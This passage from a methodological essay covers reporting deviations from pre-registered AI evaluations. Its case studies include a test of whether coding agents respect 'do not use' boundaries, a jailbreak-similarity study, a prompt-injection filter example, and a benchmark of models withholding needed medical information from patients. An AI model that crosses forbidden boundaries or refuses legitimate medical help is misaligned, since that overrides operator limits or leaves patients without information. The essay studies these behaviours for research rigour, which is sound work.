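| Unregistered draft | Notes about testing a second assistant, which never reached a plan | Nothing, unless the team ran something; pilots belong in the pilot record |
| Superseded plan | Version 1, which version 2 replaced before the test | Links to both versions, their dates and a list of the differences |
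| Withdrawn decision | French emails, which are in version 1 but not in version 2 | What, when and why; what data existed; the narrower claim |
| Registered work that never ran | The check on 500 clean emails, which is in the final plan but which nobody carried out | The same, with a "not run" entry among the results |

A superseded plan often contains several withdrawn decisions. A link to the old file doesn't properly disclose them, because few readers will compare two long documents line by line. Registered work that never ran is also a deviation, since the plan in force still included it. Teams can easily forget to log it because they may run out of money or time without ever deciding to drop the work.

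A report should briefly mention an early observation that inspired the study, even though it can't list every idea the team had. *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, an audit of claims that smaller versions of language models perform as well as the originals, began when the researcher reran one compressed model and found that about 6.3% of its answers had switched between right and wrong, although its overall score hadn't changed. The paper reports this observation as the project's origin but excludes it from every calculation, because it came before registration and from a type of comparison that wasn't on the registered list. The paper uses a registered result instead. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the two models had identical scores, but in half of those 145 they still differed on more than 7% of the questions.

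### A coding-agent study and its changing list of models

Dhuri's test of written rules for coding agents has an unusually full record of dropped decisions. The agents worked in small code repositories with no rules file, a one-page rules file, or a neutral file of about the same length. Some repositories contained a boundary the agent was supposed to respect, such as a route into a service marked "do not use".

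| Date in 2026 | Event | Agents or models | Runs per condition at each boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October | Version 1.0 of the plan appears on Zenodo | Five agents | 25 |
| 18 October | A wider list goes into the text of the next version | Seven models | 35, if all seven took part |
| 23 October | Version 2.0 appears, with an addendum that shortens the list | Four agents | 20 |
| 24–25 October | The agents run | Four agents, three of them at the boundaries | 15 |
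| 14 November | Version 2.1 appears, with notes on the tools' terms of use | No change | No change |

The main text of version 2.0 still lists seven models, while its addendum lists four. Dhuri dropped the other three before the run and gave a reason for each in the addendum, but someone who read only the main text would think they had disappeared after registration. The newest version of the plan is no more reliable, because it appeared three weeks after the run. Authors therefore have to state which version was in force. Dhuri does this by comparing the study with version 2.0 throughout, except where an entry names version 1.0.

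Shortening the list of models also changed which verdicts were possible. The plan allowed no verdict with fewer than 20 runs per condition. A verdict that the rules file made no real difference at a boundary needed at least 35, because the plan required the 95% interval to stay within 10 percentage points either side. With 20 runs, the interval would extend about 16 points either side even if no agent ever crossed the boundary. The study could therefore have reached this negative verdict only if all seven models on the longer list had taken part. After Dhuri cut the list to four, the results could still support the rules file but could no longer show that it made no real difference. Then one agent's prepaid credit ran out, which left 15 runs per condition, too few for any verdict.

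Each step had an ordinary practical reason, and nothing suggests that Dhuri wanted to avoid a negative result. But a reader told only that "some models were unavailable" would miss the effect on the verdicts. When a team drops part of a sample, it should recalculate what the remaining sample can show and report that beside the change.

### How 300 planned runs became 180

A mistake in the program that launched the agents caused the most serious departure from the plan. Three of the four boundaries involved requests to a simulated service. For these, Dhuri built a gate, a simple filter that blocked and logged forbidden requests. Dhuri planned to run all three conditions without the gate, to see whether agents crossed the boundaries, and then to repeat the no-file and rules-file conditions with the gate as a reference. Instead, the program ran those two conditions only with the gate.

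The gate blocked every attempt to cross a boundary, so the recorded crossing rate was 0 of 15 both with and without the rules file, whatever the agents tried to do. Dhuri explains that the study therefore can't show whether the rules file changes what an agent does at a boundary. Instead of that comparison, the paper reports the number of attempts the gate blocked and labels it as descriptive.

Dhuri wrote the program on 21 October, two days before publishing version 2.0. In the project's working log, the program was recorded as matching the registration on 21, 22 and 23 October, although nobody had reread the passage about the gate. Dhuri found the mistake on 12 November, the day after running the statistics.

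Counting the runs would have exposed the problem earlier. With four agents and 15 repositories, the plan required 300 runs at these three boundaries, 180 without the gate and 120 with it, but the program launched only 180. A team can prevent this kind of loss by generating a list of runs from the plan and comparing it with what the program is about to launch.

The registered wording may have contributed to the mistake. It describes the gate as "additionally recorded" in two conditions, which implies that the same conditions also run without it. The two sets of runs appear explicitly only in an operating manual that Dhuri didn't publish. Readers can work out what the plan meant, but a published list of runs would have made it clear.

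### Three conditions nobody ran

The final plan contained three further conditions. In one, the agent would write its own rules file. In another, the file would contain an outdated rule. In the third, the agent would see the rules again at every step of the task, but only if a first analysis suggested that their effect was fading.

The condition with repeated rules was not run because Dhuri sensibly postponed the first analysis. Dhuri was going to check by hand whether each apparent bug was real, without knowing which condition it came from. Running the analysis straight after the main runs, as planned, would have revealed results by condition. On 25 October Dhuri decided to wait, and noted the decision in the log. The analysis was run on 11 November and showed that two agents met the criterion, but by then the period for runs had ended.

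This explanation is convincing because it was written at the time, when Dhuri had not seen the results. The study still lost a registered condition. A program that printed only "run" or "don't run" for each agent would have revealed much less and left it possible to run the condition. The loss may not matter much, because every apparent bug in the finished code turned out to be a false alarm, so the criterion was probably triggered by noise.

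The other two conditions are less well documented. Before any data existed, Dhuri moved them into an optional program, to be run if time and money remained, although the plan had made the agent-written file a standard condition. Nobody launched the program, and the log contains no decision about it after the main runs. Dhuri points out that the missing credit explains why one agent didn't run these conditions but not why Claude Code didn't. Readers therefore can't tell when or why Dhuri gave them up. Without them, the study can't compare human-written rules with agent-written ones.

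### Putting the important change where readers will see it

Dhuri lists the departures from the plan in a table of 19 rows, which differ greatly in importance. One row concerns a time limit and is marked as not a departure, because the addendum had already set the new limit. The script error that undid the study's central comparison is in the eighth row, in the middle of a long passage of file names and dates, where a reader skimming the table could miss it.

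Dhuri prevents this by naming three rows that change what the data can show: the script error, the smaller number of runs at the boundaries, and the agent whose credit ran out. Only the script error changes a conclusion. Dhuri singles it out and also explains it in the abstract and opening summary, so readers who never reach the table will still know about it.

Such a short list depends on the author's judgement, and a fourth row arguably belongs there. The study's most striking result is that the agent Codex CLI passed 67.7% of the hidden tests with the rules file and 99.0% without it. But Dhuri had launched Codex CLI without specifying a model, so it ran on a newer one than the plan named, and the addendum wrongly stated that the model was fixed. Dhuri notes that no registered verdict depends on this, but anyone who wants to repeat the finding needs the right model. The opening summary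 helpfully mentions the change right beside the result.

The table's last row shows why the full list is still necessary. The row lists five registered analyses that are missing from the paper, with a reason for only one. The omission is probably harmless for the main hypothesis, because every pair in that comparison tied at zero, but readers have to work this out themselves. One more sentence in the row would have explained it.

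Where a paper reports a dropped plan or design decision can depend on how the change affects its claims. A change that alters the main claim belongs in the abstract, and one that alters how to read a single result belongs beside that result. Everything else can go in an appendix or the amendment log. Dhuri's results table keeps a row for each of the nine registered hypotheses, including one that the study never tested and four without a verdict, plus a row marked "no data" for the agent-written rules. With this format, removing a hypothesis leaves a visible gap.

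### An audit that withdrew its own headline

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, the researcher had to withdraw a rule after publishing results based on it. The paper audits 17 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, checking whether each rests on enough test questions. The number required depends on the margin, the largest difference in score that still counts as equal. The registered rule set the margin at 2 percentage points, and added "(and at the claim's own margin when it states one)".

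| Stage | How the researcher applied the rule | Claims with too few questions |
|---|---|---|
| First pass | Margin of 2 points for every claim | 1 of 12 |
| Second reading | Each source's largest reported difference as its margin | 5 |
| Exclusion of one claim | As above, without a claim about image captions | 4 |
| Amendment of 31 July 2026 | 2 points again, with the captions claim still excluded | 1 of 11 |

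The second reading was wrong because no source had stated a margin. The researcher had treated the largest difference measured in each source as if it were a stated margin. This made the test extremely strict, and an evaluation was less likely to pass the closer its compressed model came to the original, because the required number of questions grows with the inverse square of the margin. At the typical rate of disagreement in the study's data, a margin of 2 points requires 1,855 questions and a margin of 1 point requires 7,420. A source with a measured difference of only 0.15 points would have needed about 330,000.

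The mistake also favoured the paper's argument, because a higher count made published evaluations look weaker. The figure of 4 was public for ten days before the researcher withdrew the rule. The amendment restored the registered margin, under which only one claim had too few questions, the same one as in the first pass. The paper quotes the registered words, so readers can check for themselves that the correction follows from the plan.

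The amendment also withdrew the range of factors by which evaluations had supposedly fallen short, 2.0 to 12.9, because it depended on the rule. The researcher didn't recalculate this range, since ten of the eleven remaining claims have enough questions at the registered margin. Any team that withdraws a rule should likewise trace its consequences, or the paper may keep a number or a sentence in the discussion that depends on the withdrawn rule.

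The captions claim remains excluded because its source measured caption quality on a graded scale, and the registered method works only for answers that are right or wrong. The first pass had scored the source on a different benchmark, which produced the audit's largest shortfall under the margin rule, a factor of 38. The researcher dropped that figure for a reason unrelated to the margin, and reports the two rulings separately. If the paper had reported only a fall from 5 to 1, readers would have taken it for a single correction.

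The paper is less clear about where the withdrawn figures are now. According to one passage, all the readings are in the released data file, but according to another, the current file omits them and the previous release still has them. Anyone who cited the figure of 4 during those ten days will need the old file. A dated notice at the top of that file, with a link to the correction, would help them more than an explanation in a later paper.

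### Keeping old versions and old verdicts

Some authors publish every version of the plan. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, studied model merging, which combines copies of a model trained for different tasks by adding up the changes that training made to each. Zhu kept the full text of seven versions of the plan, numbered 1.0 to 1.6, and added a table briefly describing each change. The first five came before any results on the models' internal states. Zhu wrote version 1.5 after the first experiment and set hypotheses in it for the next ones, but still judged the first experiment by the rules of version 1.4.

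This record helps readers trace a decision that turned out badly. In version 1.2, before collecting the data, Zhu set the numerical precision for each experiment and chose a low precision for the first. Version 1.6 added a check on that choice, with rules for interpreting the result. The check found that rounding accounted for 75% to 90% of one quantity in that experiment.

Seven full documents would be hard to use without the table, though it would be better if it dated every version instead of only the first. Zhu also lists the outcomes of 14 original predictions, of which seven held, four failed and three were partly right. This second table shows the failed predictions, which a version history would leave out because it shows only what the author intended to test.

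Another problem arises when researchers develop a new way to interpret finished experiments. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots use stored memories. They organized the results around four questions and acknowledge that they developed this framework after the experiments ended. Their main table keeps each experiment's verdict under its original rules and labels one later comparison "post hoc, no verdict".

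One result shows why the old verdicts matter. In a game where the robot's camera went dark, access to memory raised the success rate from 69.5% to 73.5%. The difference was statistically significant, so a more generous rule would have counted it as a success. But the registered criterion was a gain of 10 points, and the upper limit of the estimate was 7.7, so Luo and colleagues report the result as below the criterion. However, their abstract doesn't mention that the framework came after the experiments, so readers who stop there may assume they designed the experiments around it.

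For a small change, one sentence can give the old rule, the timing and the reason, so no table is needed. For example, the email team might write: "We planned to exclude replies of under ten words but dropped this rule before the first run, because many refusals are that short."

If a team has replaced so much of its plan that calling the study pre-registered would mislead readers, it can use the term only for the tests covered by what remains of the plan and describe the rest as exploratory. If no dated plan covered the data, the team should not use the term at all, even if it kept careful notes.

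### What carries over from clinical trials

Under the 2025 edition of CONSORT, the standard checklist for papers on randomised trials in medicine, researchers should report important changes made after the trial began, including any outcomes or analyses they had not specified beforehand, and give reasons. They should also state where readers can find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan.

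ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the earlier versions of each entry, and readers can compare them. A trial that stops before its first participant joins is marked "withdrawn", and one that stops early after that is marked "terminated". The investigators give a short reason, and the entry stays public. AI security researchers could use the same two words for their experimental conditions to show whether each one had produced any data.

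CONSORT also includes a flow diagram that follows participants from recruitment to analysis. A security paper could use one to follow runs. Dhuri, for example, scored 444 sequences of work, each by one agent in one repository. Of these, 348 entered the analysis, 12 were repeats to measure random variation, and 84 failed. All 84 failures came from one agent, which ran out of prepaid credit in 83 of them and reached the time limit in the other. The diagram could start earlier, with the conditions that were never run.

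The CONSORT rules for reporting clinical trials need two adjustments for security evaluations. They cover changes made after the trial begins, which makes sense when recruiting the first patient takes months of preparation. A security team can run a complete pilot in an afternoon before its official start, so even a change made before that start may follow a disappointing result. The team should therefore report anything it dropped after its first pilot run. CONSORT also lets authors decide which changes are important. In a security evaluation, a change is important if it could alter the main result, the choice of verdict or the range of systems and attacks that the claim covers.

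The checklist below applies these points to the French emails, assuming that the team ran a small pilot first.

| Question | Email team's answer |
|---|---|
| What did the plan contain? | 100 French emails, with a separate hypothesis about them |
| Which version had it, and which dropped it? | Version 1 had it; version 2 dropped it on 2 March |
| Why? | Nobody on the team could check French replies |
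| What data existed? | A pilot with 12 French emails; no test cases |
| What had the team seen? | All 12 outcomes, including 5 attacks that got past the filter |
| What else depended on it? | The comparison between languages |
| What can the paper no longer claim? | That the filter works in any language but English |
| Where is the old text? | Link to version 1, with its hash |

The pilot result will make some readers suspicious, which is fair because the team's reason, though it may be true, was also convenient. Twelve emails are too few to show how well the filter works in French, but a company with French-speaking customers would want to know about those five attacks before relying on it.

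### Dropping a design because it is dangerous

Security researchers sometimes drop a condition because describing it would help attackers. They can usually disclose that it existed, when they dropped it and how it affects the results, without explaining how the attack works.

Suppose the email team tests five kinds of attack with 40 cases each. With the filter on, four kinds succeed in 4 cases each, while the fifth succeeds in 20. The overall success rate is 36 out of 200, or 18%. If the team removes the fifth kind because it is too dangerous to describe, the rate becomes 16 out of 160, or 10%. The team may withhold the wording of the attack and even its name, but it should still report the 18%. If attackers could use a separate figure for the fifth kind to find the flaw, the team can report only the total until the vendor has fixed it.

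If the team dropped the attack before running it, it has no rate to report. The paper can say that the team planned a fifth kind of attack, dropped it before any run because the affected product had no fix, and has no evidence about whether the filter stops it.

Readers can't check a team's claim that details are too dangerous to publish, so a team could use it to hide an embarrassing result. The team can reduce this suspicion by putting the design and any outcomes in a sealed file with a salted hash. An outsider, preferably the body that coordinates the disclosure, can then read the file and confirm in writing that the danger is real and that the paper describes the timing and the data accurately. Readers of Maple and colleagues' jailbreak benchmark, for example, know that its published rate covers eleven of the twelve attacks, and an attacker learns very little from that.

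If the team registers a working attack by mistake, publishing a corrected version won't remove it, because the public version history keeps the old one available. The team should ask the register's operators to hide the dangerous text and leave a dated notice in its place. It should also keep an exact copy of the original so an auditor can later confirm what was removed.

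## How well registered plans are followed and checked

A registered plan protects readers only if the researchers follow it or report where they departed from it, and if someone checks the paper against it. Researchers have measured how often this happens in medicine and psychology, where registration is older. In AI, most of the evidence comes from authors' reports on their own studies.

### Positive results before and after registration

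*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 on. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were in the public register before publication.

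In 12 of the 25 registered trials, a heart-related measure other than the main outcome improved significantly. If the researchers had been free to pick their main outcome afterwards, almost half of these later trials could have reported a success, not far below the 57% of earlier trials that did.

The comparison can't show that registration caused the fall, because something else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. Kaplan and Irvin checked some alternatives. For example, the later trials didn't face tougher comparisons, since 64% used a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones. But it is harder to rule out that good new heart drugs had become rarer.

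Psychologists can compare registered and unregistered studies from the same years, which avoids confusing the effects of registration with changes over time. But researchers choose whether to register, and those who do may be more careful anyway or may study questions with less certain answers.

*The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* reports a median effect of 0.16 in registered studies and 0.36 in unregistered ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* reviewed 515 studies that linked brain measurements to psychological traits, and found significant results less often in the few that mentioned a registration. Scheel and colleagues (2021) found a much larger gap for Registered Reports, whose plans reviewers approve in advance.

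*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) summarises Scheel's result and makes a closer comparison. It leaves out Registered Reports and pairs each of 193 registered studies with an unregistered one from the same year that cited similar work. The researchers expected fewer positive results and smaller effects in the registered studies but found neither. The registered studies did have larger samples and more often included an advance calculation of the sample size needed.

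| Comparison | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered | Why it can't establish cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart trials, Kaplan and Irvin | 8% | 57% | All the registered trials are later |
| Registered Reports, Scheel and colleagues | 44% | 96% | Reviewers also improved the plans, and the topics differed |
| Brain studies, *Brain Association Studies in 2024* | 81% | 97% | Only 26 studies mentioned a registration, and their authors chose to register |
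| Matched pairs, van den Akker and colleagues | No lower than unregistered | – | Authors chose to register |

The matched comparison may have missed a difference because it counted results differently for registered and unregistered studies. For registered studies, the researchers took one result per hypothesis. For unregistered ones, they counted every result that wasn't exploratory or a routine check, which could make a paper with many side results look less successful than its main claims alone would. Vaccaro cites the comparison as evidence that registered studies report smaller effects and more null results, but the comparison found no evidence of either.

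Parapsychology offers an unusual test because most scientists believe the effects it studies don't exist. Parapsychologists used a forerunner of Registered Reports long before psychologists did, and those reports contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles, according to *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026). If telepathy isn't real, every significant result in its favour is an error, so a lower rate of significant results is easier to interpret here than in heart medicine. But in parapsychology too, researchers chose whether to submit a plan.

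### Deviations that authors don't report

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked all 27 studies that the journal *Psychological Science* published with a "Preregistered" badge between February 2015 and November 2017. They compared each paper with its plan and sent their findings to the authors for comment. Only two studies had followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation, 15 disclosed some and nine disclosed none.

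These counts don't measure how many conclusions were wrong, because a corrected typo and a new main outcome each count as a deviation. The audit also covers an early period, when few psychologists had practice writing plans. Still, it shows that a badge is weak evidence that the researchers kept to their plan.

In their COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues checked trials in leading medical journals for one of the more serious deviations, a change to the outcomes registered beforehand. They looked for outcomes that had disappeared and new ones that the authors had added without saying so, then wrote to the journals to ask for corrections. *RegCheck* (2026) lists the project among a dozen or so studies, from several fields, that found deviations to be common.

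The RegCheck paper suggests that so many deviations go unreported because comparing a plan with a paper line by line is tedious. Reviewers may skip it, and authors may not notice their own deviations. In the survey of psychology editors about deviations, only 9% said their journal told reviewers to check for them.

### A medical benchmark scored two ways

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tests whether six language models withhold medical information that a patient needs. The study covers 60 invented cases and scores each reply for omission harm, from 0 for a workable way forward to 4 for a refusal to engage. An appendix lists each registered test beside the test that Gringras ran.

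Gringras's first registered hypothesis was that every model's median omission harm would exceed 0.5. The plan was to average the scores for each case and leave out empty replies. Gringras instead tested the replies individually and gave GPT-5.2's empty ones the worst score, 4. All six models meet the hypothesis under this scoring, but GPT-5.2 does not under the registered scoring (p = 0.08). In the main run, 85 of its 86 empty replies had reached the limit on output length, so they were probably technical failures rather than refusals. The paper reports both results in the same paragraph.

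The benchmark's best-known claim is probably that models tell doctors more than patients about the same case. The registered tests, one for each model, were significant for three of the five models. The p-value of 0.003 in the abstract comes from an extra test that combined all five.

Other deviations affect the whole study. The plan excluded pilot data, yet 540 of the 785 scores behind most of the results come from a pilot. The main evaluator, a language model following a detailed protocol, was also supposed to score all 3,600 replies in the main run, but it scored only 245.

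Gringras had also planned to compare this evaluator's scores with physicians' scores, and to revise the evaluator's instructions if the scores agreed too little. Instead, two physicians graded 100 replies for comparison with a different judge. Only seven of those replies also had a score from the main evaluator. It gave them an average omission harm of 1.43, while the physicians gave 0.14 and 0.00. This sample is very small. The physicians also used the other judge's more lenient scoring rules, which explains at least part of the gap, and the planned comparison could have shown how much.

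Gringras reports all of this, so readers can discount the results accordingly. If the paper had said only that the study was pre-registered, they would have trusted it too much.

### A prediction that came out backwards

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked how far chance in a model's training affects which attacks work on it. They took models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 different large collections of text, with three runs per collection that differed only in their random seed. Chang and colleagues made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, for 150 models in all. They tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on every model, 20 times each, and measured how similar any two models were in which prompts worked on them.

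| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The researchers had predicted that changing the data would lower the correlation at least as much as a new run would. A new run on the same data lowered it by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by another 0.032. The new run therefore had the larger effect, by 0.141 (95% interval 0.128 to 0.152).

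The failed prediction makes the finding more believable because the researchers committed to their measure while expecting a different result. However, the abstract presents the finding without mentioning the prediction, which appears in an appendix. The researchers could have added a sentence to the abstract saying that the result surprised them.

Another registered test passed because of how the researchers grouped the attack templates. They had predicted that templates with similar success rates would swap places between two runs at least twice as often as between two copies of one run. The registered calculation gave a ratio of 3.1, but they then realised that their grouping automatically raised the swap rate between runs. A different grouping, which they chose after seeing the data, gave a ratio of about 1.5, below the registered threshold. They report both ratios.

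A third prediction was that copies of one run would stay closely matched even after safety training on different data, and they wrote down beforehand what each possible result would mean. The correlation was only 0.558, so under that rule they compared runs only among models with the same safety training.

The appendix also lists 11 changes made after registration, how each affected the reported numbers, and 11 analyses chosen after seeing data. It restates the predictions in the paper's own terms, so an independent check would require the original files.

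### No outside audit yet

Outsiders do not seem to have published an audit comparing a group of registered AI studies with their plans, although one would be easy to miss in such a scattered field. *IatroBench* and the jailbreak study are unusually open, so they are a poor guide to what other authors leave out.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), a related audit, examines how academic papers that evaluate AI represent what the technology can do, and it had its own registered plan. The researchers had promised to deposit their log of how they settled disputed cases, but they offer it only on request. They say that their smaller deviations from the plan have no meaningful effect on the results. This may well be true, but readers have to request the list of those deviations to check.

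An audit of AI studies could follow Claesen and colleagues' method, and 27 studies would be enough for a useful start. The auditors would first have to find out whether they could open each plan and which version was in force. They should also record which deviations changed a conclusion, since a count alone would give Gringras's use of pilot data the same weight as a spelling mistake.

### Who could compare the plan with the paper

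In a Registered Report, peer reviewers comment on the plan before the data exist, so they can ask for a better judge or a stronger attacker. After the experiment, they check the paper against the plan they approved. There is little evidence on how much this adds to ordinary registration. In *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, the average effect was 0.18 in 16 Registered Reports and 0.22 in 73 other registered studies, a difference that chance could easily explain.

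Registered Reports are hard to use in AI security because a provider may replace the model while reviewers are still reading the plan. They suit slower questions, such as whether a kind of defence works across several generations of models, and projects that need months to recruit human attackers.

Conference reviewers have less time, and they may not be able to see the plan. In *Auditing the Audit* (2026), a study of how audits of AI benchmarks go wrong, the researchers left the plan out of their submission because it would have revealed who they were. They listed their deviations, which included dropping one of three models and cancelling a check by human raters. They then renamed their measure and withdrew claims that depended on that check, following a fallback rule in the plan. Reviewers could not check this account against the plan itself. Authors can avoid the problem by submitting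 an anonymous copy of the plan, which the main registries can provide.

A conference could check a random sample of registered papers instead of all of them. If it audited one in five, an author who hid a deviation in each of five papers would have about a 67% chance of being audited at least once. Some security conferences already have committees that rerun authors' code, and these committees could compare the paper with its registered plan at the same time.

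When a company can't publish its plan or its logs, an outside evaluator can read both in private and state publicly whether the company ran the tests it registered. The company shouldn't be able to choose which findings the evaluator publishes, or to end the contract after an unwelcome one.

### Software that checks plans

The tool *RegCheck* helps people compare a registration with a paper. It uses a language model to find the passages in each that deal with the same decision.

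Such tools reduce the amount of reading, but someone still has to judge what they find. Suppose a plan contains 40 commitments and the researchers broke three. A tool that catches 90% of broken commitments and wrongly flags 5% of kept ones would produce about three correct warnings and two false ones. Across 200 such papers, people would have to rule out roughly 370 false warnings.

Authors can also build checks into their own projects. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), a program links each registered rule to the verdict the analysis produced. Another check fails if the paper omits a limitation the researchers wrote down before collecting data. The researchers say they would have preferred different verdicts on two of the registered rules. These checks make it harder to forget an awkward result, but outsiders still need to see the plan.

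### When an AI system writes the plan and the log

AI systems can now carry out most of a registered study. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), Claude designed, ran, analysed and wrote up the experiments, directed by a human author who takes responsibility for them. Most of the studies that called a model had a plan before the first call. The author reports two exceptions and two amendments that weren't recorded before the steps they governed.

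The plans and reports went through repeated reviews, which the project archived in full. The nine studies took a total of 74 rounds, including 21 for the study behind the main results. In every study, the second-to-last round still found substantive problems. This suggests that the reviews were demanding, but also that one clean round is weak evidence that no problems remain.

Few readers will work through 74 reviews, so a long record can hide a problem as well as omitting it would, even when nobody intends this. An AI system can write a detailed reason for every change in seconds, and a person may approve the whole list without reading it.

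Reviews by AI systems can also miss important problems. Marincat obtained five AI-assisted rulings on the protocol for the study of 60 small systems, but the study's software still scored the systems too early. Marincat rightly describes the rulings as help with procedure, not peer review. A model that writes the plan, runs the study and checks the result may repeat its own mistake at each step.

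Someone should select what readers need to see first. The main text of *What Does a Harness Repair?* lists four items from the record of its second study that bear on a result, and an appendix gives the complete list. A human author should write this short account, or at least check it, and should be able to explain each item without asking the AI system.

AI agents could also make some checks easier. The software that runs them often logs every command, so an auditor could see whether an agent opened the results before it amended the plan. The auditor would still need some assurance that the log is complete.

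### The cost in time

Many AI researchers will object that planning slows them down when a rival may publish next week. Writing the plan for a small test can take longer than running the test.

Van den Akker and colleagues found that registered studies didn't take longer to publish than the unregistered studies they were paired with, and scored better on several measures of impact. This is only partly reassuring, because some of the registered studies had won a $1,000 prize for being published, and the sample contained only published papers, so it can't show how many registered projects researchers abandoned.

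Researchers don't have to register everything. The email team can spend weeks trying out filters freely, then write a short plan for the final comparison, most of which it would need for the paper anyway. The team can reasonably skip registration if a result is easy to reproduce and nobody will rely on it before someone has reproduced it.

### Room for discovery

Security researchers have more reason than psychologists to fear that registration will stifle discovery, because finding a new attack often means following a hunch, failing and trying something else.

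Chang and colleagues registered a detailed plan for their jailbreak study, but their main finding still contradicted their prediction. Some of their interpretation came from analyses they chose after seeing data. They labelled those analyses exploratory and kept them in the paper. For one question, they then used an exploratory result to choose the settings of a new registered test.

Registration can still discourage discovery indirectly. A team that has written a long plan may finish a dull experiment when it should be pursuing an unexpected result. If reviewers dismiss exploratory findings as worthless, authors will also have a reason to leave them out. Conferences that ask for registered plans should therefore welcome papers that only report a new attack and the evidence that it works.

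### A label without a usable plan

The word "pre-registered" can make a weak study look careful. Some authors use it for plans saved only on their own computers, and others register plans too vague to violate. A vague plan leaves few deviations to report, so readers who only count deviations will favour it over a specific one.

Reviewers could ask for the facts behind the label "pre-registered" rather than ban it, since a ban wouldn't help authors with good plans. The email team might write, "We published the plan on 1 March, two days before the first test run. We amended it three times without having seen any outcomes, and one later deviation affects the main result." This statement should link to the version of the plan in force and to the list of changes. A team that has to keep its plan private should say who has read it and when others will be able to.

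Researchers can publish a specific plan, follow it exactly and still run a poor test. Following the plan also doesn't answer Rubin's objection that nobody can know a plan's error rate if researchers would have changed the plan for different data. Reviewers therefore still have to assess the attacker, the judge and the sample as they would in an unregistered study.
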